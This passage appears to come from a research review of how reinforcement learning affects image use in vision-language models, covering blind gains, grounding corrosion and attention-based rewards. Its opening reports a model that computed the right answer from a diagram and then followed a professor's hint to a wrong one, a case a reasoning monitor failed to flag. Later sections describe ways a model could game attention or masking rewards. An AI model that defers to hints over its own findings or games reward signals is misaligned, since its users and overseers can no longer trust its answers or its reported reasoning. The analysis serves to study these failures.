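The modality monitor did better on Qwen2.5-VL, whose short solutions often contained visible gaps in reasoning. In one, the model calculated an angle of 55 degrees, found that this was not among the options, and chose the suggested 90 without explanation. The hint monitor did better on the reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking models because these models often mentioned the hint. The modality monitor tended to misclassify their long, fluent solutions as visual reasoning.

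In the clearest case, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking used a diagram to work out that the length of a tangent was 2√3, which was option D, and got the same length by a second method. It then noted that the professor had said C, and answered C. Most of its reasoning was based on the diagram, but its answer was not. The modality monitor judged the response to be visually grounded, although its instructions were to reject any answer that contradicted the model's own observations.

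The monitor's weakness may account for some of these errors, though GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same on the subset where the team tried it. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training on reasoning, because Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL-Thinking are from different model generations. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues do not describe any of the four models in this test as trained on caption-bridged traces.

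## Reinforcement learning with and without the image

Those who hope reinforcement learning will restore a student's use of images assume that the model has no easier way to earn more reward. Ye and colleagues tested this by training copies of one model on the same questions with and without the pictures. On ordinary geometry problems, the 3B model trained without diagrams gained more than half as much as it did when trained with them. On problems that can't be solved without the picture, training without pictures produced almost no gain.

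All the models trained in these experiments started from the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with no cold start on caption-bridged traces. The experiments therefore show how rewards affect a model that already interprets images fairly well, but not whether rewards would restore image use in a student model that had partly lost it.

### Geometry problems without their diagrams

Ye and colleagues ran 100 steps of GRPO on the 3B model, using 1,288 problems from Geometry3K and rewarding only correct answers. They kept the image encoder frozen. One version showed the model each problem's diagram. The others removed the diagram or replaced it with a caption or a plain grey canvas. The team ran each version three times with different random seeds and tested the trained models on 601 other problems.

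Before training, the model solved 17.5 per cent of the test problems with their diagrams, 9.0 per cent with grey canvases and 6.8 per cent with no image. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added.

| Shown during training | Gain, tested with diagrams | Gain, tested with grey canvases | Gain, tested with no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 23.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
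| Nothing | 13.7 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Grey canvas | 12.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Training on grey canvases produced 52 per cent of the gain from training on diagrams. With the 7B model, the share was 78 per cent (116 extra correct answers, compared with 149 for diagrams), but the team ran each condition only once and the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 64 to 92 per cent. The team calls the improvements from grey canvases *blind gains*.

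These gains nearly vanished when the test diagrams were missing, so the models had not made them by learning to answer from the text alone. In the triangle problem from the first section, a model could learn from text-only practice to apply Pythagoras's theorem more reliably, then read the lengths 13, 12 and 9 using an ability it had before training. A caption-bridged student could improve in the same way, so higher accuracy after GRPO is weak evidence that it has recovered any lost use of images.

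Training with the diagrams added a further 11.3 points for the 3B model and 5.5 for the 7B model. This extra gain may not come entirely from better reading of diagrams. GRPO learns from groups of attempts that contain both right and wrong answers. A model that can see the diagrams probably produces more such groups, so it gets more training on every skill, including algebra.

### What models learn without images

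Some of the gain from training without the image came from stating answers clearly. The scoring program could not extract an answer from the untrained 3B model's output on 104 of the 601 problems. On the other 497, training on diagrams added 20.0 points and training on grey canvases added 10.1, or about half as much, which is nearly the same share as on all 601 problems.

Blind training also improved one skill that requires the image. Ye and colleagues tested the models on pairs of plots, where the task was to read the value of a point marked by an arrow. The untrained model read both plots correctly in 32.0 per cent of pairs. Training on geometry diagrams raised this by 14.3 percentage points, and training on grey canvases by 13.8. Rewards can apparently bring out a visual ability that the model never uses during training.

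The same training did little to improve results on the earlier test of finding a named point on an unmarked plot, where the model had solved 45.5 per cent of pairs before the training. Training on diagrams raised that score by 1.8 points, which is within the range the team had set in advance as equivalent to no change, and training on grey canvases lowered it by 2.8 points.

In an analysis with a slightly different scoring program, the three models trained on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of these failures were common to all three. The three models nearly always gave the same wrong answer, and 14 times that answer was 1 when the correct value was −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so missing images can't be the cause. Training on geometry problems, where lengths and angles are positive, may have made negative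 answers less likely. A reversed sign could account for up to 15 of the 39 shared errors. If training did have this effect, some of what looks like weaker reading of the plot is a bias against negative answers.

Training without images also improves accuracy on physics problems. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 problems that GPT-5 mini had judged to need their images, once with the images and once with black rectangles in their place (blind training). They tested it on four versions of each test problem, which move the information step by step from the text into the image. When the text contained everything, accuracy rose from 9.9 per cent to 18.3 after normal training and 20.9 after blind training. When the image contained everything, accuracy rose from 6.4 per cent to 10.8 after normal training and 13.0 after blind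 training. Blind training was thus slightly better even on the version that required the image.

Xiang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the two versions widened, from 3.5 points to 7.5 after normal training and 7.9 after blind training. But a gap in points tends to grow as accuracy rises. Accuracy on the picture version fell from 65 per cent of accuracy on the text version to 59 per cent after normal training and 62 per cent after blind training, a much smaller change. There is still no sign that real images taught the model to read diagrams better.

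They also deleted part of the question text during blind training to find out where the gains came from. On MathVerse, the peak gain during training fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost zero with all of it deleted. Deleting only the numbers, the formulas or the answer options usually left some gain. The model was evidently learning from many small regularities in the wording and from general practice in solving problems.

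*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking result, but it is hard to interpret. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with GRPO, averaged 62.0 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks with images and 58.3 without, against 43.0 for the base model. They describe removing the images during testing, which would mean the trained model hardly needed them. On Geometry3K, however, their model scored 34.1 per cent without images, whereas the 7B models that Ye and colleagues trained scored about 13 per cent with grey canvases. In Gao, Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the base model fell to 8.0 per cent when they hid part of each picture.

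The figures would make more sense if Gao and colleagues had removed the images during training and restored them for the test, but their description of the method doesn't support that reading. On that reading, the model trained without images would have made 81 per cent of the full gain, close to the 78 per cent that Ye and colleagues found. This mismatch between the figures and the described method makes the result poor evidence for either kind of blindness.

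### Loss of grounding in long training

Training for longer with real images can make a model worse at reading plots while its geometry score stays high. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps in two separate runs and tested it at intervals on Geometry3K and on the pairs of plots with a named point. All results are percentages.

| Step | Geometry3K, first run | Plot pairs, first run | Geometry3K, second run | Plot pairs, second run |
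|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

By the end of training, both runs scored more than 25 points above the untrained model on geometry and 4 to 5 points below it on the plots. The 95 per cent intervals for the two drops exclude zero. The team calls this *grounding corrosion*.

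The geometry scores also fell after step 200, so part of the late decline may be general damage from overtraining. The first run answered only three more geometry problems correctly at step 400 than at step 100, but 137 of its 601 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

These runs were longer than the 100-step runs, and the team also let the image encoder change, used an unfiltered set of problems and added a reward for following the answer format. The changing encoder is a plausible cause of the difference, since it can alter the visual tokens, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the longer training. Ye and colleagues cite a related finding by Phan and colleagues that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mathematics scores but lowered its score on outlining objects in images.

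### Scenes that require the picture

The results reverse when a model cannot earn the reward from the text alone. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked questions that describe a point without naming it, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one plot with eight points, the lowest is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second plot, only K8 is moved, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6.

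As with the earlier pairs of plots, a model that ignores the pictures and always chooses its most probable answer can't get both plots right, because it gives the same answer for each and the correct answers are −1 and 6. A model that guessed at random among the 14 possible coordinates would get both right about once in 196 pairs.

The team trained the 7B model on 2,880 questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate, as above, and half asked only which point fits the description. They kept scenes with 20 points for testing. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the required format. The table gives each model's accuracy on single questions in the 20-point scenes and the number of pairs like the K8 pair where it got both members right. Every model received the real pictures in the test.

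| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy on single questions (%) | Both members right, of 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 14 |
| Real pictures, 30 steps | 74.0 | 29 |
| Real pictures, 100 steps | 87.5 | 40 |
| Grey canvases, 30 steps | 38.5 | 12 |

Over four random seeds, models trained for 30 steps on real pictures were 35.4 points more accurate than models trained for 30 steps on grey canvases. When the team replaced the test pictures with grey canvases, the models trained on real pictures answered none of the 200 questions correctly.

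The model learned to find points as well as read their coordinates. On 35 of the questions, the untrained model couldn't identify which point fitted the description. Training on real pictures raised accuracy on those questions from 14.3 to 62.9 per cent, while training on grey canvases left it at 14.3 per cent.

The grey-canvas result needs careful interpretation, because that model received hardly any feedback on its answers. GRPO compared five attempts at each question. If the chance of a correct attempt is p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

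1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

Without the picture, the untrained model answered correctly 0.3 per cent of the time, so the chance of a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers, was about 1.5 per cent. With grey canvases, 2 to 5 per cent of the groups of coordinate questions were mixed in the first step of training, compared with 58 to 67 per cent with real pictures. The model trained on grey canvases had no shortcut to learn and mostly practised the answer format.

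The same formula helps explain the blind gains in geometry. The 3B model solved 9.0 per cent of the Geometry3K test problems with grey canvases. If it had the same chance of solving each training problem, about 38 per cent of groups would contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

The coordinate experiment changed only the language part of the model, so the improvement came from better use of the same visual tokens. This is the study's most encouraging result for a student model that learned to underuse its visual tokens during fine-tuning.

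But the improvement is narrow. Accuracy on the separately built pairs of plots with a named point rose from 76.8 to 94.8 per cent after 100 steps, while scores on pairs of tables and plots with a marked point changed by at most 5.3 points. After only 30 steps on the coordinate scenes, the model's score had fallen from 53.6 to 45.7 per cent on BLINK, the set of perception tasks, and from 68.2 to 53.2 per cent on MathVista. On a third set of ordinary problems, nearly all the loss was on multiple-choice questions, so the training may have partly weakened the model's ability to handle answer options.

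Mixing the two kinds of problem avoided most of this damage. When a third of the training questions were coordinate scenes and the rest were ordinary problems, the model's scores on BLINK and MathVista stayed slightly above their starting levels. Accuracy on 20-point scenes rose by 27.5 percentage points in 30 steps, compared with a rise of 33.0 with coordinate scenes alone and a fall of 1.0 with ordinary problems alone. Each mixture had only one run.

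### A caption beside each picture

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues avoided the lack of feedback by keeping the real picture in each training prompt and adding a caption of the scene that often revealed the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the captions without seeing the questions. From the captions alone, the untrained 7B model could answer 58.0 per cent of the coordinate questions on 8-point scenes and 44.5 per cent on 12-point scenes.

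When trained with captions, the model earned almost full reward by step 30, as it did without them, but it learned much less about reading the pictures. Its accuracy on 20-point scenes, tested with the picture alone, rose by 12.0 points, against 32.3 for models trained on the same pictures without captions. Adding captions at test time raised its accuracy to between 61.0 and 65.5 per cent, depending on the seed, which is still below the 73.0 per cent or more that the models trained without captions reached from the picture alone.

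Ye and colleagues conclude that the model learned to read the caption. It must also have learned something from the pictures, since many of the training questions couldn't be answered from the caption. Part of the difference could be that the model had fewer mistakes to learn from when it was given captions. At the start of training, it answered more than half of the questions correctly with captions and about a third without them.

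Training reward alone would suggest the opposite conclusion about captions. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that adding captions to pictures made rewards rise faster in two visual puzzles and two simple games. In a puzzle about finding the longest path, the model made little progress from pictures alone but quickly approached the maximum score with captions. The models trained with captions were scored with the captions present, so their rewards don't show how well they would have read the pictures without them.

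In both the caption experiment and caption-bridged training, text supplies what the model would otherwise have to read from the picture. But a caption-bridged student never sees the caption in its prompt, so during GRPO it has to get the facts from the picture unless the question states them. The experiment's result is therefore a stronger warning about problem sets whose questions repeat the diagram's contents, because a student gains little there from looking at the diagram again.

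### Medical models with the right, blank and wrong image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) used medical questions to compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions of it that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had already trained with GRPO for *MedVLThinker*. One version was trained on medical questions without images, the other on questions about figures from medical papers. Both started from the instruction-tuned model, so neither had a caption-bridged cold start.

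Zafar and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each one with the correct image, with a uniform grey image and with a random image from the same benchmark. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks. The last column is the share of answers that changed when the random image replaced the correct one.

| Training | Correct image (%) | Grey image (%) | Wrong image (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
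|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Questions without images | 56.2 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Questions with images | 58.8 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

The model trained with images had the highest accuracy and changed its answers least often. Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improved accuracy but weakened grounding.

The evidence that accuracy improved is weak. The 2.2-point gain amounts to nine questions out of 400. On the full versions of the same four benchmarks, the scores in *MedVLThinker* average 62.3 per cent for the base model and 60.6 per cent for the version trained with images, a loss of 1.7 points.

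The fall in changed answers, from 193 questions to 159, is less likely to be chance, but only part of it suggests that the model relied less on the image. The share of questions it got right with the correct image and wrong with the other fell from 26.8 to 23.2 per cent, or 14 questions. Half of the total fall came from the model switching less often between wrong answers (from 7.5 to 3.2 per cent), which could simply mean that the trained model's errors were more stable.

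An unchanged answer can also be correct, since two different scans may both show a normal liver when the question is whether the liver is normal. The claim that 60.2 per cent of the trained model's answers "ignore image content entirely" is therefore too strong.

PMC-VQA, the benchmark made from figures in medical papers, shows the clearest sign of a shortcut. After training with images, accuracy on it rose from 50 to 57 per cent with the correct image, but from 29 to 48 with a grey one and from 25 to 44 with a wrong one. Assuming guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains with a grey image rose from 0.16 to 0.72. The model had trained on other questions written by GPT-3.5 from the same dataset, and it probably learned regularities in their wording. On the other three benchmarks together, accuracy with grey images fell slightly, from 48.3 to 45.7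 per cent.

Two other results that Zafar and colleagues emphasise are weaker. On pathology slides, the model trained without images scored lower with the correct slide (56 per cent) than with a wrong one (65 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from 21 points worse with the correct slide to 5 points better, so the difference may be due to chance. On one set of radiology questions, the same model kept 81 per cent of its accuracy with grey images, but so did the untrained model.

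The published example of a model ignoring its image is also contrary to the average results. It appears in Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary of the study for general readers. The question is whether the liver is normal, but a chest X-ray replaces the abdominal scan. The model trained without images responds that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, then describes a normal one anyway. The model trained with images identifies the problem and gives no definite answer, although its answers changed least often overall.

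A later study, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), tested four medical models, apparently including the same two. The model trained with images scored the highest of the four without an image, at 54.8 per cent, and marginally the lowest with the correct images. The 54.8 per cent is well above the 46.2 per cent that Zafar and colleagues measured with grey images. A grey rectangle may lower a model's accuracy in a way that a missing image doesn't, so the two tests are not interchangeable.

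### Reinforcement learning after a cold start

No published study appears to have started from a caption-bridged cold start and measured accuracy without the image both before and after reinforcement learning. The closest training sequence is in *MedVLThinker*, where Huang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to text-only medical questions, then applied GRPO to questions with images. That cold start was not caption-bridged, and the team measured only ordinary accuracy.

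The cold start lowered average accuracy on six medical benchmarks from 53.5 to 43.8 per cent. GRPO then raised it only to 46.6 per cent, recovering less than a third of the loss. (The paper's text gives 53.1 for the figure after GRPO, but the six scores in its table average 46.6.) GRPO on the same image questions without the cold start reached 53.7 per cent.

Accuracy recovered most on PMC-VQA, the dataset that supplied the questions for GRPO, rising from 34.6 to 43.2 per cent. Some of this recovery may not have depended on the images, since the version without a cold start also gained substantially on PMC-VQA with grey images. On pathology slides, accuracy fell further, from 56.4 to 51.4 per cent.

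Paired plots could show whether a caption-bridged student regains its use of images. A researcher could test the base model and the student on the plots, train one copy of the student further with real images and another with grey canvases, then test both copies. If the student solved a smaller share of pairs than the base model, that would suggest it had become worse at using images during the cold start. If only the copy trained on real images recovered, the recovery would have depended on those images.

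## Whether reinforcement learning raises attention to the image

Ordinary rewards for correct answers seem to raise attention to the image only slightly, even when the model gets better at saying what the image shows. Several teams have therefore added rewards for attention itself. These rewards almost guarantee that measured attention rises, so it is more useful to check whether the model also improves on tests that the reward doesn't target.

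### Learning to act from pictures

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four environments shown as images. The model crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes in FrozenLake and combines two playing cards to make 12 in EzPoints. It pushes boxes onto targets in Sokoban and looks for objects in simulated rooms in Navigation. For each environment, they trained one copy of the model with 150 steps of GRPO and another with supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert games.

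Like caption-bridged traces, the fine-tuning data contain reasoning written without the image. A program wrote the reasoning for each move from the game's internal state, such as the positions of the player and nearby obstacles, and the team paired it with a picture. However, these traces are short and formulaic, and they lack the long self-checking found in a reasoning model's traces.

To test perception separately from play, the team showed the models still pictures and asked how many holes or boxes there were, what number was on a circled card, and which object was straight ahead. GRPO improved the answers in all four environments, by up to about 11 percentage points, while fine-tuning did not improve them. In a further test on FrozenLake, GRPO raised the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 42.2 to 51.9 per cent.

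The two methods weren't compared on equal terms. GRPO used about 19,200 games, with 16 starting positions and 8 attempts at each per step, while the fine-tuned copy made four passes over 2,400. The fine-tuned copy had also learned to reply with moves, so it might have answered some questions in the wrong form, and the team doesn't report how often that happened. They didn't apply GRPO to the fine-tuned copy, so the experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning repairs a loss caused by fine-tuning.

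### Where the improvement arose

To locate the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal vectors. They probed the output of the image encoder and two of the language model's 36 layers, one in the middle and one at the end. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent before and after GRPO, except for the encoder, where it gives the range throughout training.

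| Model and environment | Image encoder | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after | Last layer, before | Last layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FrozenLake | 65.6–68.9 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Sokoban | 20.7–23.6 | 47.9 | 63.6 | 46.4 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, FrozenLake | 70.6–74.4 | 78.9 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |

The encoder's accuracy barely changed, while the language layers' accuracy rose. The language layers get all their information about a picture from the encoder, so they can't contain more of it than the encoder's output does. Their higher scores mean that the information is in a form a small classifier can extract more easily, and GRPO made extraction easier still.

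The model used only part of this information when it answered. Before training, a probe of the last layer counted the holes correctly in 80.6 per cent of FrozenLake pictures, but the model itself was right on only 28.9 per cent. Even a gain of 11 points would bring it only to about 40. (The probe had the advantage of training on labelled pictures for this one task.)

### A small shift in attention

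The team also divided the average attention on image tokens, and on text tokens, by the average over all tokens. During GRPO, this ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 for image tokens and fell from 2.698 to 2.660 for text tokens. If the input contains only these two kinds of token, about 72 per cent of them must be image tokens, and the image's total share of attention rose from about 24.5 to 25.8 per cent. Without the same measurement for the fine-tuned copy, it is unclear whether this small shift is specific to reinforcement learning.

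To test whether more attention to the image helps, Zhang and colleagues added a constant λ to the untrained model's attention scores for image tokens in the second half of its layers. This multiplies the weight of each image token by e^λ relative to the text. Accuracy rose from 28.9 to 33.9 per cent on FrozenLake, from 82.2 to 83.3 on EzPoints, from 25.0 to 27.9 on Sokoban and from 78.8 to 80.5 on Navigation. Adding the constant to text tokens instead lowered accuracy on FrozenLake to 23.3 per cent.

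These gains amount to only 9 more correct answers out of 180 on FrozenLake, 2 out of 180 on EzPoints and 4 out of 140 on Sokoban. The intervention was also much stronger than the change it was meant to imitate. The smallest non-zero λ that the team tried, 0.25, raises the weight of the image relative to the text by 28 per cent, whereas GRPO raised it by about 7 per cent. Extra attention can therefore help a little, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift during GRPO caused most of the improvement. Adding the constant to the GRPO-trained models raised FrozenLake accuracy by a further 3.9 to 7.8 points, so GRPO had left much of the possible benefit unused.

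### Published models before and after reinforcement learning

Attention to the image also changed little in larger training runs. Luo and colleagues measured their visual attention score, the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the system prompt, for three models before and after reinforcement learning. ReVisual-R1 stayed between 10 and 15, while Open Vision Reasoner (OVR) and MiMo-VL stayed above 15. ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka, whose training went straight to reinforcement learning, scored below 10, and their base model scored 7.5.

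Ordinary rewards therefore moved none of the five models to a different range. The ranges are wide, and a rise as small as the one in the agent study would take the base model only from 7.5 to about 7.9. The comparison rules out a large effect on ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka, but not a moderate one on the others.

Perception can recover without any such jump in attention. OVR's text-only cold start had lowered its scores on several perception tests, including POPE and RealWorldQA. Wei and colleagues then trained it with proximal policy optimisation for 900 iterations on about 300,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Proximal policy optimisation is an older method related to GRPO, but it estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of comparing a group of attempts. They report that this effectively recovered the lost perception. The finished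 model scored 73.6 per cent on CharXiv's descriptive questions, which ask about the basic contents of charts, compared with 67.3 for the base model.

OVR's result is the most encouraging one for the idea that ordinary rewards can repair damage from a cold start. In the medical experiment by Huang, Wu and colleagues, GRPO recovered less than a third of the accuracy lost in a text-only cold start, but OVR's reinforcement learning was unusually long and varied. It is still unclear what recovered, because if the cold start mainly changed the model's output style, rewards could correct that without changing how the model uses the image. OVR's traces were also not written from captions.

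When Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning on perception tasks alone, rewards rose but responses didn't grow longer. They take this as a sign that this kind of training scales poorly. Response length may be the wrong measure, however, since models often read images less accurately when they reason at length.

### Rewards for attention

Jian and colleagues designed a reward against visual forgetting, the decline in reliance on the image as a solution grows longer. For Reflection-V, they added the attention reward

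r_attention = (attention to the image in the second half of the response) / (attention to the image in the first half)

which they measured in the last layer and gave only to correct answers. The total reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 times this ratio and a small bonus for the right format. If attention in the second half is a quarter of what it was in the first, a correct answer earns an extra 0.125. If attention doesn't fall at all, it earns an extra 0.5.

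Luo and colleagues used a similar reward in the last stage of training their AVAR model. The reward uses the same ratio as their visual attention score, averaged over the response and all layers. They too gave it only to correct answers, with a weight of 0.3. If the ratio was on the same scale as that score, a correct answer would have earned 1 point for correctness and about 4 for attention.

Adding attention to the reward makes GRPO favour solutions during which the model attends more to the image. Even a small weight on attention can have a large effect. If all the attempts at an easy problem are correct and in the right format, their rewards differ only in attention, so the model is in effect trained on attention alone. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the resulting advantages are the same size whatever weight the developers chose.

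A higher ratio after training shows that the training worked, but the model may not be using the image more carefully. GRPO acts on the text, so the model could learn to write sentences during which it attends more to the image. It could also raise Reflection-V's ratio by attending less to the image at the start. If the image's share of attention is 0.40 in the first half and 0.10 in the second, the ratio is 0.25. Lowering the first share to 0.20 would double the ratio to 0.50 with no extra attention in the second half. AVAR's ratio likewise rises if the model attends less to the system prompt. Neither reward distinguishes attention to a relevant part of the image, such as a label on a diagram, from attention to a blank corner.

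### Accuracy with and without the attention rewards

Jian and colleagues trained models with and without the attention reward, starting either from the base model or from the model given a cold start on interactive traces. The table shows average accuracy (%) across five benchmarks.

| Cold start | Attention reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive traces | Yes | 50.5 | 56.4 |
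| Interactive traces | No | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| None | Yes | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| None | No | 46.7 | 51.8 |

The reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points after the cold start and by 0.7 or 0.8 points without it. These gains are small, but accuracy rose on every benchmark in all four comparisons. The cold start made about three times as much difference as the reward.

The Reflection-V paper includes two more independent tests. Reflection-V's visual dependence fell more slowly over a response than OpenVLThinker's, and its HallusionBench score was 53.9, compared with 49.5 for the base model. But both tests covered only the finished model, so the results may be due to the interactive traces rather than reinforcement learning.

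During reinforcement learning, AVAR's visual attention score rose from 13.8 to 18.9, and its average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 52.6 to 56.1. Accuracy rose most on the vision-only version of MathVerse, by 6.4 points, and less on the two perception tests, MMStar (1.3 points) and HallusionBench (2.3 points). Luo and colleagues conclude that the attention reward keeps the model from reverting to text-only reasoning. But they report no run with ordinary rewards from the same cold start, so the 3.5-point average gain combines the effect of the attention reward with that of reinforcement learning on 17,900 more examples.

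Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO with and without a reward for the share of attention that falls on the image. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.8 per cent with the reward and 51.6 per cent without it. With the reward, scores rose by 1.6 points on HallusionBench but fell by 0.9 on Geometry3K. Tian and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't show whether a model makes effective use of what it attends to.

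This near-zero result isn't conclusive. The team kept the weight of 0.1 from their own method, and the image's share of attention was usually below 0.3, so the attention reward could add only about 0.03 to the score of a correct answer. A bonus that small would matter mainly in groups where every attempt was correct. The team also doesn't say whether attention to the image rose.

### Where the model attends

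Rewarding a model for attending to the relevant part of the picture seems more useful than rewarding it for sustaining its attention to the picture. *Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added three rewards to the one for a correct answer. For each of 38,657 training problems, a large vision-language model listed keywords for what the picture shows and drew boxes around the regions needed for the answer. People then checked the results.

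The keyword reward is higher when a solution mentions more of the listed words and mentions them later. The memory reward is 1 plus the image's share of attention at the end of the response minus its share at the start. The region reward is the proportion of visual attention inside the boxes, with more weight on later tokens. Wrong answers can receive all three rewards, whereas Reflection-V and AVAR reward attention only when the answer is correct.

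The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with each reward removed in turn. All figures are percentage accuracies, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

| Rewards in training | Average | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.4 | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.8 | 56.2 | 64.8 |
| Correct answers and all three | 57.6 | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| Without the keyword reward | 55.9 | 57.9 | 65.4 |
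| Without the memory reward | 56.5 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
| Without the region reward | 55.5 | 58.2 | 63.8 |

The three rewards together raised the average by 2.8 points. Removing the memory reward, the one most like Reflection-V's, lowered the average the least, and removing the region reward lowered it the most. These drops differ by about a point or less, so the ranking could change in another run.

The keyword reward may help even if it doesn't raise attention to the image, because it encourages the model to state more of what the picture shows. Later steps then have more correct facts to build on. Bansal and colleagues found a similar benefit from beginning each training trace with a caption.

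Chen, Xu and colleagues also show that attention to the image declined more slowly in Remember-R1 than in the base model. But they had rewarded the model for this, and they don't plot attention for the version trained only on correct answers, so the curves add little to the accuracy results.

### Questions about the picture during reasoning

Tian and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with vision-anchored policy optimisation (VAPO), which tests whether the model can still read the picture partway through its reasoning. Before training, GPT-5 writes 10 true and 10 false short claims about each picture without seeing the question. For the triangle from the first section, a true claim might be that the label 12 is on the line from A to D, and a false one that the right-angle mark is at B.

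During training, the model writes its solutions as usual. The team then cuts each solution at 20 random points, adds a claim at each cut, and has the model judge it with a single "yes" or "no". The picture stays in the input. If s is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, a is the position of the cut and T the length of the solution, the perception reward is

R = Σ w · s / Σ w, where w = exp(1.5 · a / T)

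A judgement at the end therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. Only a correct solution receives an extra 0.1 · R.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 51.5 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 55.9 after VAPO. The VAPO model scored higher than the GRPO model on MMStar (63.0 against 58.9) and HallusionBench (57.4 against 53.2). With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the average on six benchmarks was 64.9 after GRPO and 68.8 after VAPO.

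Experiments on a smaller set of 5,000 training problems support the idea that the gain came from practice in perception. Ordinary GRPO averaged 49.0 per cent on six benchmarks. Adding claims to the training set as extra questions raised this only to 49.3, while using the same number of claims as a reward raised it to 51.0. With all 20 claims, the average reached 52.5. It was only 49.8 when the claims concerned general knowledge or logic, which the model could often judge without the picture, and 50.6 when they concerned the question, which the model could judge from its own reasoning.

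The model's accuracy on the claims is weaker evidence, because the reward targets it directly. In the base model, accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, or chance, as the reasoning went on. After VAPO it stayed near 90 per cent throughout. A model could achieve some of this improvement by describing more of the picture in its solution, then judging claims from that description. The team doesn't give the same curve for ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear how much ordinary rewards would have raised accuracy.

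A better independent test was to show the model the picture again during reasoning. This had raised the accuracy of Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker by about 1.5 points, but the VAPO-trained model evidently gained nothing, as its average went from 56.0 to 55.8. However, VAPO training started from the instruction-tuned model, so the result doesn't show whether the method would help a model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces written from captions.

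### Rewarding dependence on the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, trained for visual dependence directly. Their method, PAPO, takes each solution the model has written and computes the probability of its tokens twice, once with the full picture and once with 60 per cent of the picture's patches masked at random. It then adds a term to the GRPO objective that is larger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. For one token, the term is

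r − ln r − 1, where r = p(token | full picture) / p(token | masked picture)

Suppose masking the triangle has the same effect as removing it. When the student writes the length of AB, "13" has a probability of 0.9 with the full picture and 0.12 with the masked one, so r is 7.5 and the term is about 4.5. When it completes "169 − 144 =", the probabilities of "25" are 0.99 and 0.97, and the term is about 0.0002. The method therefore acts mainly on the few tokens that need the picture.

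The term also gives the model an easy way to score higher without reading the full picture any better. If the model lowers the probability of "13" with the masked picture from 0.12 to 0.01, the term rises from 4.5 to about 84. Wang and colleagues found that training could collapse in this way, with the model's output becoming more random for both the full and masked pictures, so they added penalties on that randomness.

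PAPO averaged 49.9 per cent over nine benchmark scores with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, against 47.9 for ordinary GRPO, and 61.7 with the 7B model, against 58.8. About 60 per cent of the 7B model's gain came from one test, counting objects in computer-drawn scenes, where the score rose from 73.9 to 89.8. That test depends heavily on the image, so the pattern suggests better perception, but the other eight scores rose by an average of only 1.3 points. The paper's largest headline improvement, 17.5 per cent, is relative to a different reinforcement learning method whose 7B run collapsed late in training.

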